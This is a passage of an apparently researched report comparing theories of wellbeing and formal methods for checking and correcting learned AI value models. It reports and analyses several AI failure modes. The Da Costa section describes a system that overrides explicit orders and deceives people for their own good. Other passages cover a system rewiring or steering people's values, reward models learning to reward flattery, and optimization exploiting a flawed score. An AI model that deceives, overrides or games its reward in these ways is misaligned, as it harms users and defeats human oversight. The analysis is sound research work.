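Johnson answered that the brain's physical states fix the experience and also shape the brain's model of itself, which produces the report. He expected reports to match experience where accuracy helped our ancestors, with possibly large blind spots elsewhere. An experimenter could therefore test the theory in ordinary cases by making someone's brain states more symmetrical and asking how she feels. However, Johnson also has to explain why perfectly regular patterns often bore people. He suggests that boredom evolved to stop people from lingering in pleasant states, but the more exceptions he can explain this way, the fewer results would count against his theory.

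If the measure did well in many such tests, doctors might reasonably use it for patients who cannot speak, but they would have much less reason to trust it over a patient who can speak and disagrees with it.

### Values in emotion and in evolution

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, also bases values on feeling, but locates that feeling in a person's concepts. One of his examples is a task in which a child points at one of two trays of treats and receives the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point at the fuller tray even though they understand that this gets them fewer treats. Someone who inferred their preferences from their choices would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

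Choices mislead partly because wanting something and liking it depend on different brain processes, and an intervention can suppress one without the other. Sotala counts mainly liking, since wanting without liking resembles an unwelcome compulsion. He proposes that a person's values are concepts that group situations in which she has received rewards, and that have therefore come to evoke good or bad feelings. For the woman who quarrelled with her sister, the idea of family might evoke warmth, while the idea of being talked down to evokes dread.

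A system built on this definition would first identify what rewards a particular person, which might include food, emotions, moral intuitions and needs such as autonomy. It would then map her concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank outcomes. If the map didn't clearly rank an outcome, the system would estimate how rewarding she would find life in that outcome and how she would come to value it.

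This last step is dangerous because she would come to value almost anything if the system rewired her brain. Sotala therefore has the system also evaluate its actions by her present values, so it may not rewire her if she would not approve. Johnson's check would not prevent the system from rewiring someone for pleasure, since that increases valence.

Feelings are not a reliable guide to what is good for someone. A person who is afraid of snakes may start to avoid zoos, and then any occasion where someone might invite her to one. The map would record her dread of invitations as accurately as her love of her children. Sotala acknowledges that his framework does not yet fully explain why people act against their own considered wishes, and that it is not specific enough to yield new predictions. He also admits that his preference for liking over wanting is a conjecture based on intuition.

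He also notes that the order in which someone thinks through her conflicts might determine which values she ends up with. He suggests that if several outcomes are possible, the system might steer her towards the values that are easiest to satisfy, provided her current values permit it. That seems risky for someone who has learned to expect little, because her values are already easy to satisfy and she may not object to the steering.

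Other proposals use evolutionary psychology to define human values as the preferences that people have because these helped their ancestors survive, reproduce and cooperate. An AI could then study values scientifically, and its findings would partly explain why some preferences are mistaken. Humans evolved to love sugar and fat when both were scarce, and the same taste now makes them ill. But the theory does not determine whether an assistant should serve the craving, the health it endangers or some compromise. Supporters have suggested that in such cases the AI should work out what humans would want if they knew more and thought longer. The standard for correcting the craving is then informed preference. Evolution can explain how the conflict arose, but reproductive success is not the same as wellbeing, since a woman without children may be doing very well.

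### Wellbeing as fit with one's model of the world

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience on which a creature carries a model of its world and acts to bring about what the model predicts. Its expectations therefore double as its preferences. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, use this to define wellbeing in one line:

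$$\text{wellbeing}(t) = \log P(d) = -\,\text{harm}(t).$$

Here $d$ is the information the person has at time $t$, and $P(d)$ is the probability that her own model assigns to it, known as the model evidence. A person fares well when things go as her model predicts. To measure this, an AI would have to infer her whole model, including its structure, from what she does and observes, and then estimate how well her life fits it. Da Costa and colleagues say that nobody has yet built a system that can do this for people whose models differ from its own.

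Suppose someone has such a system and wants it to prevent harm. Da Costa and colleagues have it choose the plan $a$ that minimizes

$$G(a) = D_{KL}\big[P(h \mid a,d)\,\|\,P(h \mid d)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{P(h\mid a,d)}\big[-\log P(o \mid h,d)\big],$$

where $h$ is the person's harm, $o$ is what the system will observe, and $d$ is now the system's own information. The first term, called risk, measures how far the harm it forecasts under the plan departs from a preferred distribution $P(h \mid d)$, which the designers could set to favour low harm. The second term, ambiguity, is large when its observations would be a poor guide to how the person is doing. A system that wasn't sure what the quarrel meant to the woman would therefore have a reason to ask her before advising.

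The definition of harm works poorly for people who have adapted to bad treatment. Suppose that after years of contempt the woman's model assigns a probability of 0.8 to an insulting dinner with her sister and 0.2 to a kind one. The formula puts her wellbeing at $\ln 0.8$, or about −0.22, at the insulting dinner and $\ln 0.2$, or about −1.61, at the kind one, so it rates the insulting dinner as better for her. A defender could reply that these numbers are wrong if she expects insults but hates them, because the model is supposed to represent how things should go from her perspective. That reply works for a woman who still wants kindness but not for one who has stopped wanting it. The formula also gives no reason to improve the dinner rather than lower her expectations, since both bring her life and her model closer together.

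Da Costa and colleagues expect an active inference system to learn to obey orders as a means of reducing harm, because disobeying people surprises them and surprise counts as harm. But they also say that the system would do what makes people better off even when people explicitly order otherwise. They suggest limiting what it can do until it understands people well, and they add that even a benevolent system might deceive people for their own good. They present all this as an illustration of how to express such ideas in mathematics, and they say clearly that the recipe is not ready for use.

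### Opportunities and questionnaires

The capability approach, which Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum developed, assesses people's lives by what they are able to do and be. A person who is fasting and a person who is starving may eat equally little, but only the person fasting could choose to eat. A check based on this approach would need information about a person's options, such as whether she could support herself if she left home, and not only about her mood or her choices. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, Alex London and Hoda Heidari apply the approach to AI. They argue that a system benefits people by improving their ability to pursue their own life plans while respecting their rights, and they count unjustified paternalism as one way a system can fail.

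The capability approach lets people live differently, since it leaves them to decide which opportunities to use. But someone has to decide which opportunities matter. Nussbaum offers a list, while Sen would leave much of the choice to public discussion.

Psychological measures of flourishing are much easier to collect. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele has proposed a short questionnaire on which people rate themselves from 0 to 10 in five areas: happiness and life satisfaction, health, meaning and purpose, character and virtue, and close relationships. It does not reduce a good life to one thing. A developer could send it to users months after a conversation, when the pleasure of a flattering reply has faded.

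Suppose a doctor is choosing between a comfortable city practice and a remote clinic. We could know in advance how she would answer after some years of each, but someone would still have to combine her answers.

| Area | City practice | Remote clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness and life satisfaction | 8 | 4 |
| Health | 8 | 6 |
| Meaning and purpose | 5 | 10 |
| Character and virtue | 7 | 9 |
| Close relationships | 8 | 5 |
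| Average | 7.2 | 6.8 |

With equal weights, the city is better for her. If meaning counts double, the averages become about 6.8 for the city and 7.3 for the clinic. The answers alone do not show which weights are right, and the doctor may have strong views about them. Self-ratings can also be too generous when people have adapted to a bad situation. For example, a woman who no longer expects friendship may give her relationships an 8.

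### Four people who might be overruled

The best cases for comparing philosophical theories of wellbeing are those where a person has said what she wants. In this report, a theory overrules her if it implies that another option would be better for her. It may still be wrong for anyone to act on that conclusion.

The first is the woman who wants to cut off her sister because she falsely believes the sister told their parents about her debts. Suppose she would want to make up if she knew the truth. The second is a woman who refuses a treatment that would keep her content and free of pain for life but end her interest in her work and friends. The third is the doctor who chooses the remote clinic, knowing that she will be lonelier and less happy there, even allowing for the satisfaction of the work. The fourth is a cheerful woman who grew up where girls did not go to school. She turns down a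 free reading class, saying that reading is not for people like her.

| Person and stated preference | Hedonism | Informed desire theory | Objective list theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sister: cut her off | Probably overrules. An estrangement over a mistake is likely to cost her more happiness than it saves. | Overrules. She would want to make up if she knew the facts. | Probably overrules. She loses a close bond for no reason, though deciding for herself also counts. |
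| Induced contentment: refuse it | Overrules. The treatment gives her more pleasure and less pain. | Does not overrule, if she would still refuse with full information. | Does not overrule. She would lose friendship, achievement and much of her autonomy. |
| Vocation: accept hardship | Overrules. By her own forecast, she will be less happy. | Does not overrule. She knows the facts and has thought it through. | Probably does not overrule. Achievement can outweigh comfort, but this depends on the list and its weights. |
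| Deprivation: decline to learn | Overrules only if reading would make her happier than she already is. | Overrules only if she declines because she doesn't know what reading would give her. | Probably overrules. Knowledge is good for her whether or not she wants it. |

All three theories lean the same way only about the sister, and for different reasons. The woman's false belief leads her towards an option that is worse by her own informed wishes, probably worse for her happiness, and destructive of a valuable relationship. A developer could therefore treat her plan as a likely mistake without choosing among the theories. If the sister were violent, though, leaving would probably be best for the woman on all three theories, and none of them would overrule her.

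This agreement depends on who told the parents, which the assistant doesn't know. So it can't simply advise her to make up, but it has good reason to ask how she knows her sister told them. The challenging reply comes close to asking this.

Only hedonism overrules the people in the contentment treatment and vocation cases, because both knowingly give up pleasure for something else. Hedonists can soften these verdicts. Followers of Mill could say that the pleasures of friendship are better in kind than the contentment on offer. Hedonists could also question the doctor's forecast, because people who do hard and useful work may find it more satisfying than they expected. But if the forecast is right, a hedonist who counts only the amount of pleasure has to say that the doctor is mistaken about her own good. The doctor might reply that she never claimed the clinic was good for her. If she goes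 purely for her patients' sake, her choice could be both admirable and bad for her, which makes the hedonist's verdict look less strange.

Informed desire theory also has difficulty with the treatment, because the woman would refuse it beforehand and be glad of it afterwards. The theory therefore needs a rule about which of her desires count. If it gives full weight to desires the treatment created, an AI could satisfy the theory by creating desires that are easy to satisfy. Most desire theorists would want to prevent this, and one way is to use Sotala's test of whether she would approve of the treatment given her present values.

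The theories divide differently over the reading class. An objective list theorist can say that the woman is missing something good, while a hedonist and a desire theorist would need to know more about her first. A capability theorist would care most about whether she could really have learned to read. If her family would punish her for attending, the offer of a class has not given her that opportunity. If she can attend freely and still declines, a capability theorist might accept her choice while worrying somewhat about why she thinks reading is not for people like her.

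Philosophers choose cases like the last three because the theories disagree about them, so the table is a poor guide to how often the theories would disagree about the ordinary questions people ask an assistant.

### If she does not care about it

The verdict on the reading class raises an objection to objective theories in general. The philosopher Ben Bradley asked how something could be good for a person who didn't care about it. Peter Railton had earlier argued that what is good for a person must be something she would find at least somewhat attractive if she were rational and aware. Without such a link, he wrote, we would have "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Philosophers call this requirement the resonance constraint. For a value model, the worry is that an AI could keep improving people's lives by the standard while they felt no better and didn't want the changes.

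Alwood (2023), in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, replies on behalf of objective theorists that the objection conflates several ideas. It might mean that nothing benefits a person unless she judges that it does, but that assumes what objective theorists deny. Desire theorists should reject this claim too. Alwood imagines John, who is convinced that nothing benefits him unless it brings him closer to God. John also has everyday desires, and when one is satisfied he insists that it has done nothing for him. On a simple desire theory, John is wrong about his own good, and he could be wrong all his life. So desire theories also allow a person to be badly out of touch with his own wellbeing.

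A desire theorist can answer that John at least wanted the things he got, whereas the woman who turns down the reading class may not want to read at all. That seems right, and it means John's case gives less support for overruling her. Alwood grants that perhaps nothing can benefit a person who is *completely* alienated from it. He points out that hedonists can accept this as easily as desire theorists, because a person who enjoys something is not completely alienated from it, even if she never wanted it.

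He then develops a version of the constraint he finds attractive, on which nothing benefits a person if it leaves her emotionally cold. Many desire theories fail this test, since a desire can be fulfilled without the person finding out or feeling anything. Some objective theories fail it too. The philosopher John Finnis held that taking part in a basic good such as knowledge is good for someone even if she finds it dry and unsatisfying. But an objective theorist could make enjoyment part of every item on the list, so that friendship or knowledge benefits people only when they take some pleasure in it.

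This revision implies that nothing can make a person's life better or worse without affecting how her life feels to her. Many philosophers reject this because of Robert Nozick's thought experiment about an experience machine, which would give people the perfect illusion of achieving things. They think someone who really achieves something has a better life than someone who only seems to. Alwood thinks his opponents dismiss the link with experience too quickly, but he doesn't claim to have settled which theory is true.

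Under the revised list, whether the reading class would be good for the woman depends partly on whether she would come to enjoy reading. If she would, she is missing something good, although she doesn't want it now. If she would be bored in every lesson and never open a book afterward, the class would do little for her. Developers could look for evidence by following women who were reluctant at first but took such classes. That evidence would be irrelevant if knowledge were good for people however they felt about it. Later enjoyment would not be enough, because the contentment treatment would pass that test too. The revised theory also requires that what she enjoys be worth having, and the theorist still relies on the list to decide that.

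## What correction requires: formal results

To correct a learned value model, a developer has to decide which of people's choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that data alone can't settle this, even for an observer who could predict everything a person would ever do. Developers therefore can't rely on more data to avoid choosing a theory of wellbeing. Other researchers have worked out how to compare a value model with a chosen standard, and what to do when the two conflict.

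### Goals and mistakes in the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with two components. A reward function $R$ represents what she wants. A planner $p$ turns what she wants into actions, and it includes all her biases. Her policy $\pi$ is what she does in every possible situation, so

$$p(R) = \pi.$$

An observer sees only $\pi$ and tries to work out $R$. But for any $R$, some planner produces the same $\pi$, because a planner can ignore $R$ and always output $\pi$.

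Suppose a rater prefers the validating reply to the woman who quarrelled with her sister, and picks the warmer reply in ten thousand other pairs too. He may value warmth and pick what he values, value coldness and reliably pick what he values least, or value nothing and pick warm replies out of habit. All three explanations predict the same votes, so collecting more votes won't show which is right. Interviewing him won't either, because his answers are also actions, and each explanation can be extended to cover them.

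The explanation on which he loves coldness is absurd, and it is natural to hope that a preference for simple explanations would exclude it. Scientists rely on such a preference whenever they draw a smooth curve through scattered points. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Now take any planner and reward function that fit a person's behaviour. Reverse the sign of the reward function, and change the planner so that it reverses the sign of whatever it receives. The two reversals cancel:

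$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

The new program is longer by little more than two minus signs. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

The simplest explanations are also useless. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate $\pi$, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for $\pi$. It takes little extra code to give a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and to add a planner that picks the largest immediate reward. But that explanation implies that the person never makes mistakes. A sensible explanation would be longer, since it would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes the price people will pay, and why the effect seems larger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step informally and don't prove it. Part of their evidence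 is that judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, and even within one person from one occasion to the next.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, so one could invent a language in which the sensible account is a single character, but only by already knowing that account. Simplicity also fails to identify the sensible account when it is measured by a program's running time as well as its length.

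A better objection is that people work out one another's goals all the time, often correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people can do this because they share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and maintain that nobody could have learned them from observation alone. In their example, Alice holds a very strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and trust the odds, or she may want the exact opposite, to flatter Bob by losing, and think from his confidence that he has the one hand that beats hers. Examining her reasoning might show which goal she has, but only to someone who already knew which parts of it represented the odds and which represented Bob's manner.

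Reward models already depend on an assumption of this kind. The Bradley-Terry formula treats raters as noisily rational: they usually pick the reply they value more, and more reliably as the difference in value grows. Without that assumption, a developer can't infer anything about what the raters value from the 70–30 split. A developer who rejects an outside standard therefore still relies on an assumption about people's rationality that psychologists have good reason to doubt.

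The theorem doesn't determine which assumption to add. A developer could assume that women looking back after a year can usually tell which reply served them better, that people fare better the more pleasure they feel, or that calm choices reveal more than angry ones. Each assumption would separate some mistakes from some goals, but observation can't show which one is right. So the result supports using *some* outside standard, but it gives no special support to a theory of wellbeing. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest assumptions would be enough, with the rest learned from data.

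The choice also affects what an AI system may do to people. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider a system that can change how someone behaves, by manipulative advertising or, in extreme cases, by drugs or brain surgery. If the system assumes that people remain rational afterwards, it treats a purchase after a manipulative advert as evidence that the buyer wanted the product. If it assumes that manipulated behaviour no longer reflects people's goals, it may count the same purchase as a loss to the buyer. The second assumption seems better, but a system that regards people as irrational can often score higher by taking decisions away from them. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their model does not yet represent self-determination.

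### Measuring how far two value models differ

A developer who has chosen a standard needs to find where it conflicts with the learned scores. Subtracting one set from the other is a poor way to do this. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that multiplying every score by a hundred creates a huge numerical difference without changing which behaviour scores best. Conversely, two sets of tiny scores can be almost equal and still rank everything in opposite orders.

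Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first removes a kind of difference known as potential shaping, which pays a system in advance for making progress and takes the payment back later. For example, an assistant might gain a point when the woman calms down and lose it when the conversation moves on. Such payments can make two reward functions look very different although they favour the same behaviour. To remove them, EPIC replaces each reward with

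$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

Here $s$ is the present situation, $a$ the action, $s'$ the situation that follows, and $\gamma$ the weight on rewards one step later. Capital letters stand for situations and actions drawn at random. EPIC then takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted reward functions and converts it into a distance,

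$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}},$$

which is 0 for perfect agreement and 1 for exact opposition.

If an assistant gives a single reply and nothing follows, $\gamma$ is 0, and the adjustment subtracts the average score for each question. Suppose a developer compares two replies to each of three questions. For the question about the quarrel, the gap is the score for validation minus the score for challenge, and the external standard favours challenge by half a point.

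| Question | Learned gap | External gap |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Essay | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Sister | 0.85 | −0.50 |

For the recipe and essay questions, the learned gaps are exactly twice the external ones, so the distance is 0. When the developer adds the question about the sister, the correlation drops to 0.71 and the distance rises to 0.38. The developer would have found no conflict if she had tested only everyday questions.

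Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the damage from training on the wrong scores. Let $R_A$ be the standard's reward function and $R_B$ the learned one, and let $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ be the best policies for each. Then the loss, measured by the standard, is at most

$$G_A(\pi_A) - G_A(\pi_B) \;\le\; \frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D,$$

where $G_A$ is the total reward under the standard, with later rewards counting for less, and $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ is the overall size of its rewards. The factor $K$ allows for situations that a trained system meets more often than the test data include them. If family quarrels make up one in a thousand test questions but half of what the trained assistant deals with, $K$ is at least 500, and the guarantee is close to worthless.

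Gleave and colleagues illustrated the danger with a simulated maze in which a point has to travel round a wall to a goal. They designed a reward function called Mirage to defeat their own method. It matched the true reward everywhere except near one spot behind the wall, where it gave a higher reward than at the goal. On data from random movement, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017, while that of a reward function learned from labelled examples was 0.036. Yet systems trained on the learned function had an average return of −5.5, close to the −5.2 of systems trained on the true reward, while those trained on Mirage averaged −30.4. When the researchers mixed random movement with expert movement, the data included the spot behind the wall more often, and Mirage's distance rose to 0.397.

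Very broad test data can also cause problems. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that EPIC evaluates learned rewards in situations unlike those in the training data, where the rewards are inaccurate. A check on advice might, for example, score a reply about the sister as though it followed a question about soup.

The STARC distances of Skalse and colleagues take account of how situations actually follow one another. They also remove a further harmless difference, which concerns how a reward is divided among the possible results of an action when its average stays the same. One version uses

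$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big],$$

where $S'$ is the situation that results from the action and $V^\pi(s)$ is the total reward to expect from situation $s$ under some fixed policy $\pi$. One then rescales both adjusted functions to the same size and measures the distance $d$ between them. Skalse and colleagues prove that $d$ is 0 exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies alike. They also show that some positive constants $L$ and $U$ satisfy

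$$L\,d \;\le\; \text{worst-case loss} \;\le\; U\,d,$$

with the loss expressed as a share of the difference between the best and worst possible totals. EPIC lacks this guarantee. In tests on small random environments with 49,152 pairs of reward functions, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.86 for a STARC distance and 0.78 for EPIC.

Estimates can still be quite inaccurate in larger environments. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9 between two equivalent reward functions and about 1.7 between exact opposites. The estimates put the reward functions in the right order, so a developer could use them to find which of several value models is closest to a theory of wellbeing, but using them to check whether a model falls within a fixed distance of the theory would be much less reliable.

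Either distance can be used only if a theory of wellbeing provides a score for every reply in the test, including replies that only a strangely trained assistant would give. Only the relative sizes of the gaps between scores matter. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that EPIC ignores changes of scale and zero point because they leave the best policy unchanged. This avoids the problem of units, but it also means the distance can't show that both replies to the woman are bad for her.

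No theory of wellbeing can score millions of replies directly. When a reward is hard to evaluate, Gleave and colleagues suggest evaluating it a limited number of times and fitting an approximation to the results. If the approximation is within $\epsilon$ of the true reward, a value model's distance from the true reward is at most $\epsilon$ more than its distance from the approximation. A developer could follow up with a few thousand people, train a welfare model on their answers and compare the value model with it. But she would still need to know $\epsilon$, and she could estimate it only by trusting the answers.

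### Testing with a few well-chosen questions

For some purposes, a developer only needs to know whether a system passes. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, compare this to a driving test, where the examiner picks a few revealing situations instead of watching the learner on every road. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) notes that an exact test would otherwise mean checking the system's behavior in every possible situation, which is often impossible. Brown and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of questions is enough to verify alignment across infinitely many environments. They also develop approximate tests for cases that don't meet these conditions, and try their tests in simple grid worlds and a driving simulation.

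A simple example shows how so few questions can be enough. Suppose a value model scores replies only by warmth and candour, adding them up with fixed positive weights. Under the standard, a unit of candour is worth more than one unit of warmth but less than two. The examiner has the model compare one unit of candour with one unit of warmth, and then with two. If the model scores the candid reply higher in the first comparison and the warm reply higher in the second, its weights meet the standard. The examiner can then predict the result of infinitely many other comparisons, such as a unit of candour against half a unit of warmth, or against five.

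The prediction depends entirely on the model using only warmth and candour. If it also rewards length, it could pass both questions and then prefer a rambling reply that harms the woman. Verification therefore requires both a standard and knowledge of how the value model works.

A test requires less from the theory of wellbeing than a distance does. The theory only has to rank the replies in a handful of test cases, and the examiner can leave out a case like the quarrel if the theory doesn't rank its replies. But passing shows nothing about the omitted cases unless something like the fixed weights connects them to the tested ones.

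### Acting while two standards conflict

Suppose the check finds a conflict. The usual way to combine evidence is Bayes' rule. If $\theta$ is the true reward function, and the two sources suggest $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ with independent errors, then

$$P(\theta \mid \theta_1,\theta_2) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\,P(\theta_1\mid\theta)\,P(\theta_2\mid\theta).$$

*Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) explains how combining evidence about a person's preferences can go wrong. In its example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. A program that infers her preference from her words assigns a high probability to toast, while one that uses her habits assigns a high probability to cake. At least one of these inferences is wrong. Multiplying the two probabilities for each possible answer gives only very low numbers, and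 rescaling them can give a high probability to an answer that nobody has reason to believe.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose mixing the behaviour that the two reward functions recommend, instead of mixing the scores. Their method, MIRD, draws a proportion $b$ at random, say 30%, and simulates a set of behaviour in which roughly that share comes from a system pursuing the first reward function and the rest from a system pursuing the second. It then finds a single reward function that would explain the whole set, and repeats the process with other values of $b$. This produces a range of candidate reward functions that lie between the two originals. They prove that pursuing any of these candidates does no worse, by the true reward, than pursuing the worse of the two originals. Mixing behaviour also reduces the problem of units, because a reward function doesn't gain influence merely by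 using bigger numbers.

The system then acts cautiously. When choosing an action $a$ in situation $s$, it maximizes

$$Q(s,a) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[\max\big(Q_r(s,\varnothing) - Q_r(s,a),\,0\big)\big].$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the system's expected total reward after the action, $Q_r$ is the same total if candidate $r$ is the true reward, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The bracketed term penalizes losing the chance to satisfy some candidate later, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

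Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried this in a toy kitchen environment. Cake and toast both start from dough, whereas pasta uses the flour directly. If one source favours cake and the other toast, a sensible robot makes dough and waits for more information. MIRD was among the best of seven methods at keeping one source from overwhelming the other, although it sometimes did nothing. Asking the woman what the quarrel was about is similar to making dough, because it is useful whichever reply turns out to be better. Helping her write a final message to her sister would rule out one of the options.

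A robot using MIRD is cautious only where its sources differ, so if both agree on something harmful, it goes ahead. Suppose Alice would really prefer pasta, and both sources are wrong in different ways. The robot makes dough anyway and uses up the flour. A variant of MIRD also considers reward functions that take some features from one source and some from the other, and a robot using it saves the flour. But this robot learns less from the agreement between the sources, so it is cautious more often.

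Both approaches need more than a score from the theory of wellbeing. Bayes' rule also requires an account of how the theory's measurements go wrong. MIRD requires a prediction of what an assistant would do if it did everything it could to raise the theory's scores. Nobody has tried MIRD outside a very small simulated world.

### The sister case with numbers

The simplest version of Bayes' rule assumes that both sources have unbiased, independent errors with a bell-shaped distribution. The best estimate is then an average in which each source has a weight of one over its error variance, so that more precise sources count for more. Suppose that the learned gap of +0.85 has a variance of 1 and the external gap of −0.5 has a variance of 0.25. Suppose also that someone has already put both on a common scale of benefit to the woman. The combined gap is

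$$\frac{0.85/1 + (-0.5)/0.25}{1/1 + 1/0.25} = \frac{0.85 - 2}{5} = -0.23.$$

The verdict changes from validation to challenge. If the external measure also had a variance of 1, the combined gap would be (0.85 − 0.5)/2 = +0.175, and the verdict would still be validation. It changes to challenge when the external variance falls below about 0.59.

Neither result is decisive. With the more precise external measure, the combined variance is 0.2, which leaves about a 30% chance that validation is better for her. It might be wiser to ask her a question than to challenge her on the basis of −0.23 alone.

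The variances matter more than anything else here, and the most important one can't be estimated from the votes. With a hundred raters split 70–30, the sampling variance of the gap is 1/70 + 1/30, or about 0.05. This measures how much the gap would vary if the developer recruited another hundred similar raters. It leaves out the possibility that what raters like differs from what is good for the woman, which accounts for most of the assumed variance of 1. If the developer used 0.05 instead, the combined gap would be about +0.63, and the external standard would hardly affect it. To justify the larger variance, the developer would have to compare ratings with wellbeing in cases where she had some independent evidence of how people fared.

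The calculation can also reveal a problem with the sources. Under the original assumptions, the two gaps differ by 1.35, which is unremarkable when the variances add up to 1.25. If each source had a stated variance of 0.04, the same difference would be almost five standard deviations. At least one source would then almost certainly be biased or less precise than stated. The average would be meaningless, so the developer would do better to find out which source is at fault.

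### When both sources share an error

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, because a theory of wellbeing and a set of ratings both depend on human judgement. Take two sources that each have an error variance of 1, and let $r$ be the correlation between their errors. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{1 + 1 + 2r}{4} = \frac{1+r}{2}.$$

With independent errors this is 0.5, so the second source halves the variance. With $r = 0.9$ it is 0.95, so the second source reduces the variance by only 5%. The two sources would also agree closely, which a developer could easily mistake for confirmation.

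Correlation can also change the weights. In the sister case with variances of 1 and 0.25, if the correlation were 0.5, it would be best to ignore the raters' votes, because the noisier source would add no information to the more precise one. So a developer who assumes independence may weight the votes wrongly even if she has both variances right.

A bias that both sources share is worse, since comparing them can't detect it. Let $g$ be the true gap, $b$ the shared bias, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ the separate errors. The two measured gaps are $g+b+e_1$ and $g+b+e_2$. Their difference is $e_1-e_2$, which doesn't depend on $b$. If both sources are biased against validation by 0.3, the combined gap of −0.23 should be +0.07, and the woman receives the wrong reply. Better measurements of the same two kinds would only make the developer more confident in the wrong result.

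This is a problem for a suggestion by Gleave and colleagues. When no true reward is available, they propose grouping reward models trained with different methods or data, and they think larger groups are more likely to be correct. That is reasonable if the methods fail in different ways. But if every method learns from people who like being agreed with, the largest group could be the models that learned to reward flattery.

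### One woman at different times

The external gap of −0.5 also combines short-term and long-term effects in a single number, without showing how they were weighed. Validation may be better for the woman tonight and worse for her in five years.

Economists often model people who overvalue the present. In period $t$, such a person values her future consumption $c_t, c_{t+1}, \dots, c_n$ at

$$u_t = v(c_t) + \beta\sum_{i=t+1}^{n}\delta^{\,i-t}v(c_i),$$

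where $v$ is the value of consumption in one period, $\delta$ discounts later periods, and a $\beta$ below 1 gives everything after today an extra discount. A common way to measure her welfare is to treat the extra discount as a mistake and remove it. This gives her long-run utility,

$$W = \sum_{t=1}^{n}\delta^{\,t-1}v(c_t).$$

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, treat the person in each period as a separate self with her own preferences over the whole life. They apply a Pareto condition, a standard requirement for combining the preferences of different people. Under this condition, if no self prefers the first of two lives and at least one prefers the second, the second must count as better overall. They prove that long-run utility violates this condition.

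The proof uses selves who don't care about the past. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.9 and two lives differ only in the first two years. The first life has a value of 10 in each of those years, and the second has 1 and then 20. The first self is indifferent, since 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19. The second self no longer counts the first year, so it prefers the second life. Later selves are indifferent. The second life is therefore better by the Pareto condition, but the two lives have equal long-run utility. Discounting isn't the cause, because the same conflict arises with $\delta = 1$ between a life of 10 and 10 and a life of 1 and 19.

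One could object that indifference to the past is unrealistic, since the woman in her second year may be glad that her first year went well. Peitler and Schlag reply that for all the selves to agree, she would have to value past consumption more than present consumption, and value it more the further back it lies. That does seem unlikely. A theorist who cares about how a whole life goes could make a more basic objection and reject the Pareto condition itself, because they need not give every passing preference a separate vote.

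Peitler and Schlag suggest rescaling each self's utility so that her worst available option counts as 0 and her best as 1, and adding the results. If selves don't care about the past, this rule favours lives that improve over time, because earlier selves look forward to later pleasures while later selves get nothing from past pleasures. They leave the question of whether this assumption is plausible to future research.

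A developer who removes an obvious bias, such as impatience, still has to decide how to measure a person's welfare. A questionnaire sent after a year records the opinion of only one of the woman's selves. The theory of wellbeing has to determine how much weight that opinion gets relative to her relief on the night she asked and to what she will think at seventy.

### What happens when a system optimizes the corrected score

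Even after careful correction, a measure of wellbeing is still a proxy. Its errors may be rare in the data a developer checks but common in a trained assistant's behavior, because training reinforces high-scoring behavior, including behavior that scores highly by mistake.

Suppose the corrected score is exactly right for 999 replies in 1,000, and wellbeing among those replies follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The remaining reply exploits a flaw and scores +5, but its real effect on wellbeing is −5. Across all replies, the correlation between score and wellbeing is still 0.95. The assistant then drafts several replies and sends the one with the highest score.

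| Drafts | Chance of a flawed reply among them | Average real effect of the reply sent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | about 0 |
| 10 | 1% | +1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | +1.8 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −2.0 |

Choosing by the score helps people when there are only a few drafts. With a thousand drafts, the assistant usually picks one that scores well because of the flaw, and its users end up worse off than if it had sent a random reply. The numbers are invented, but Mirage had the same structure.

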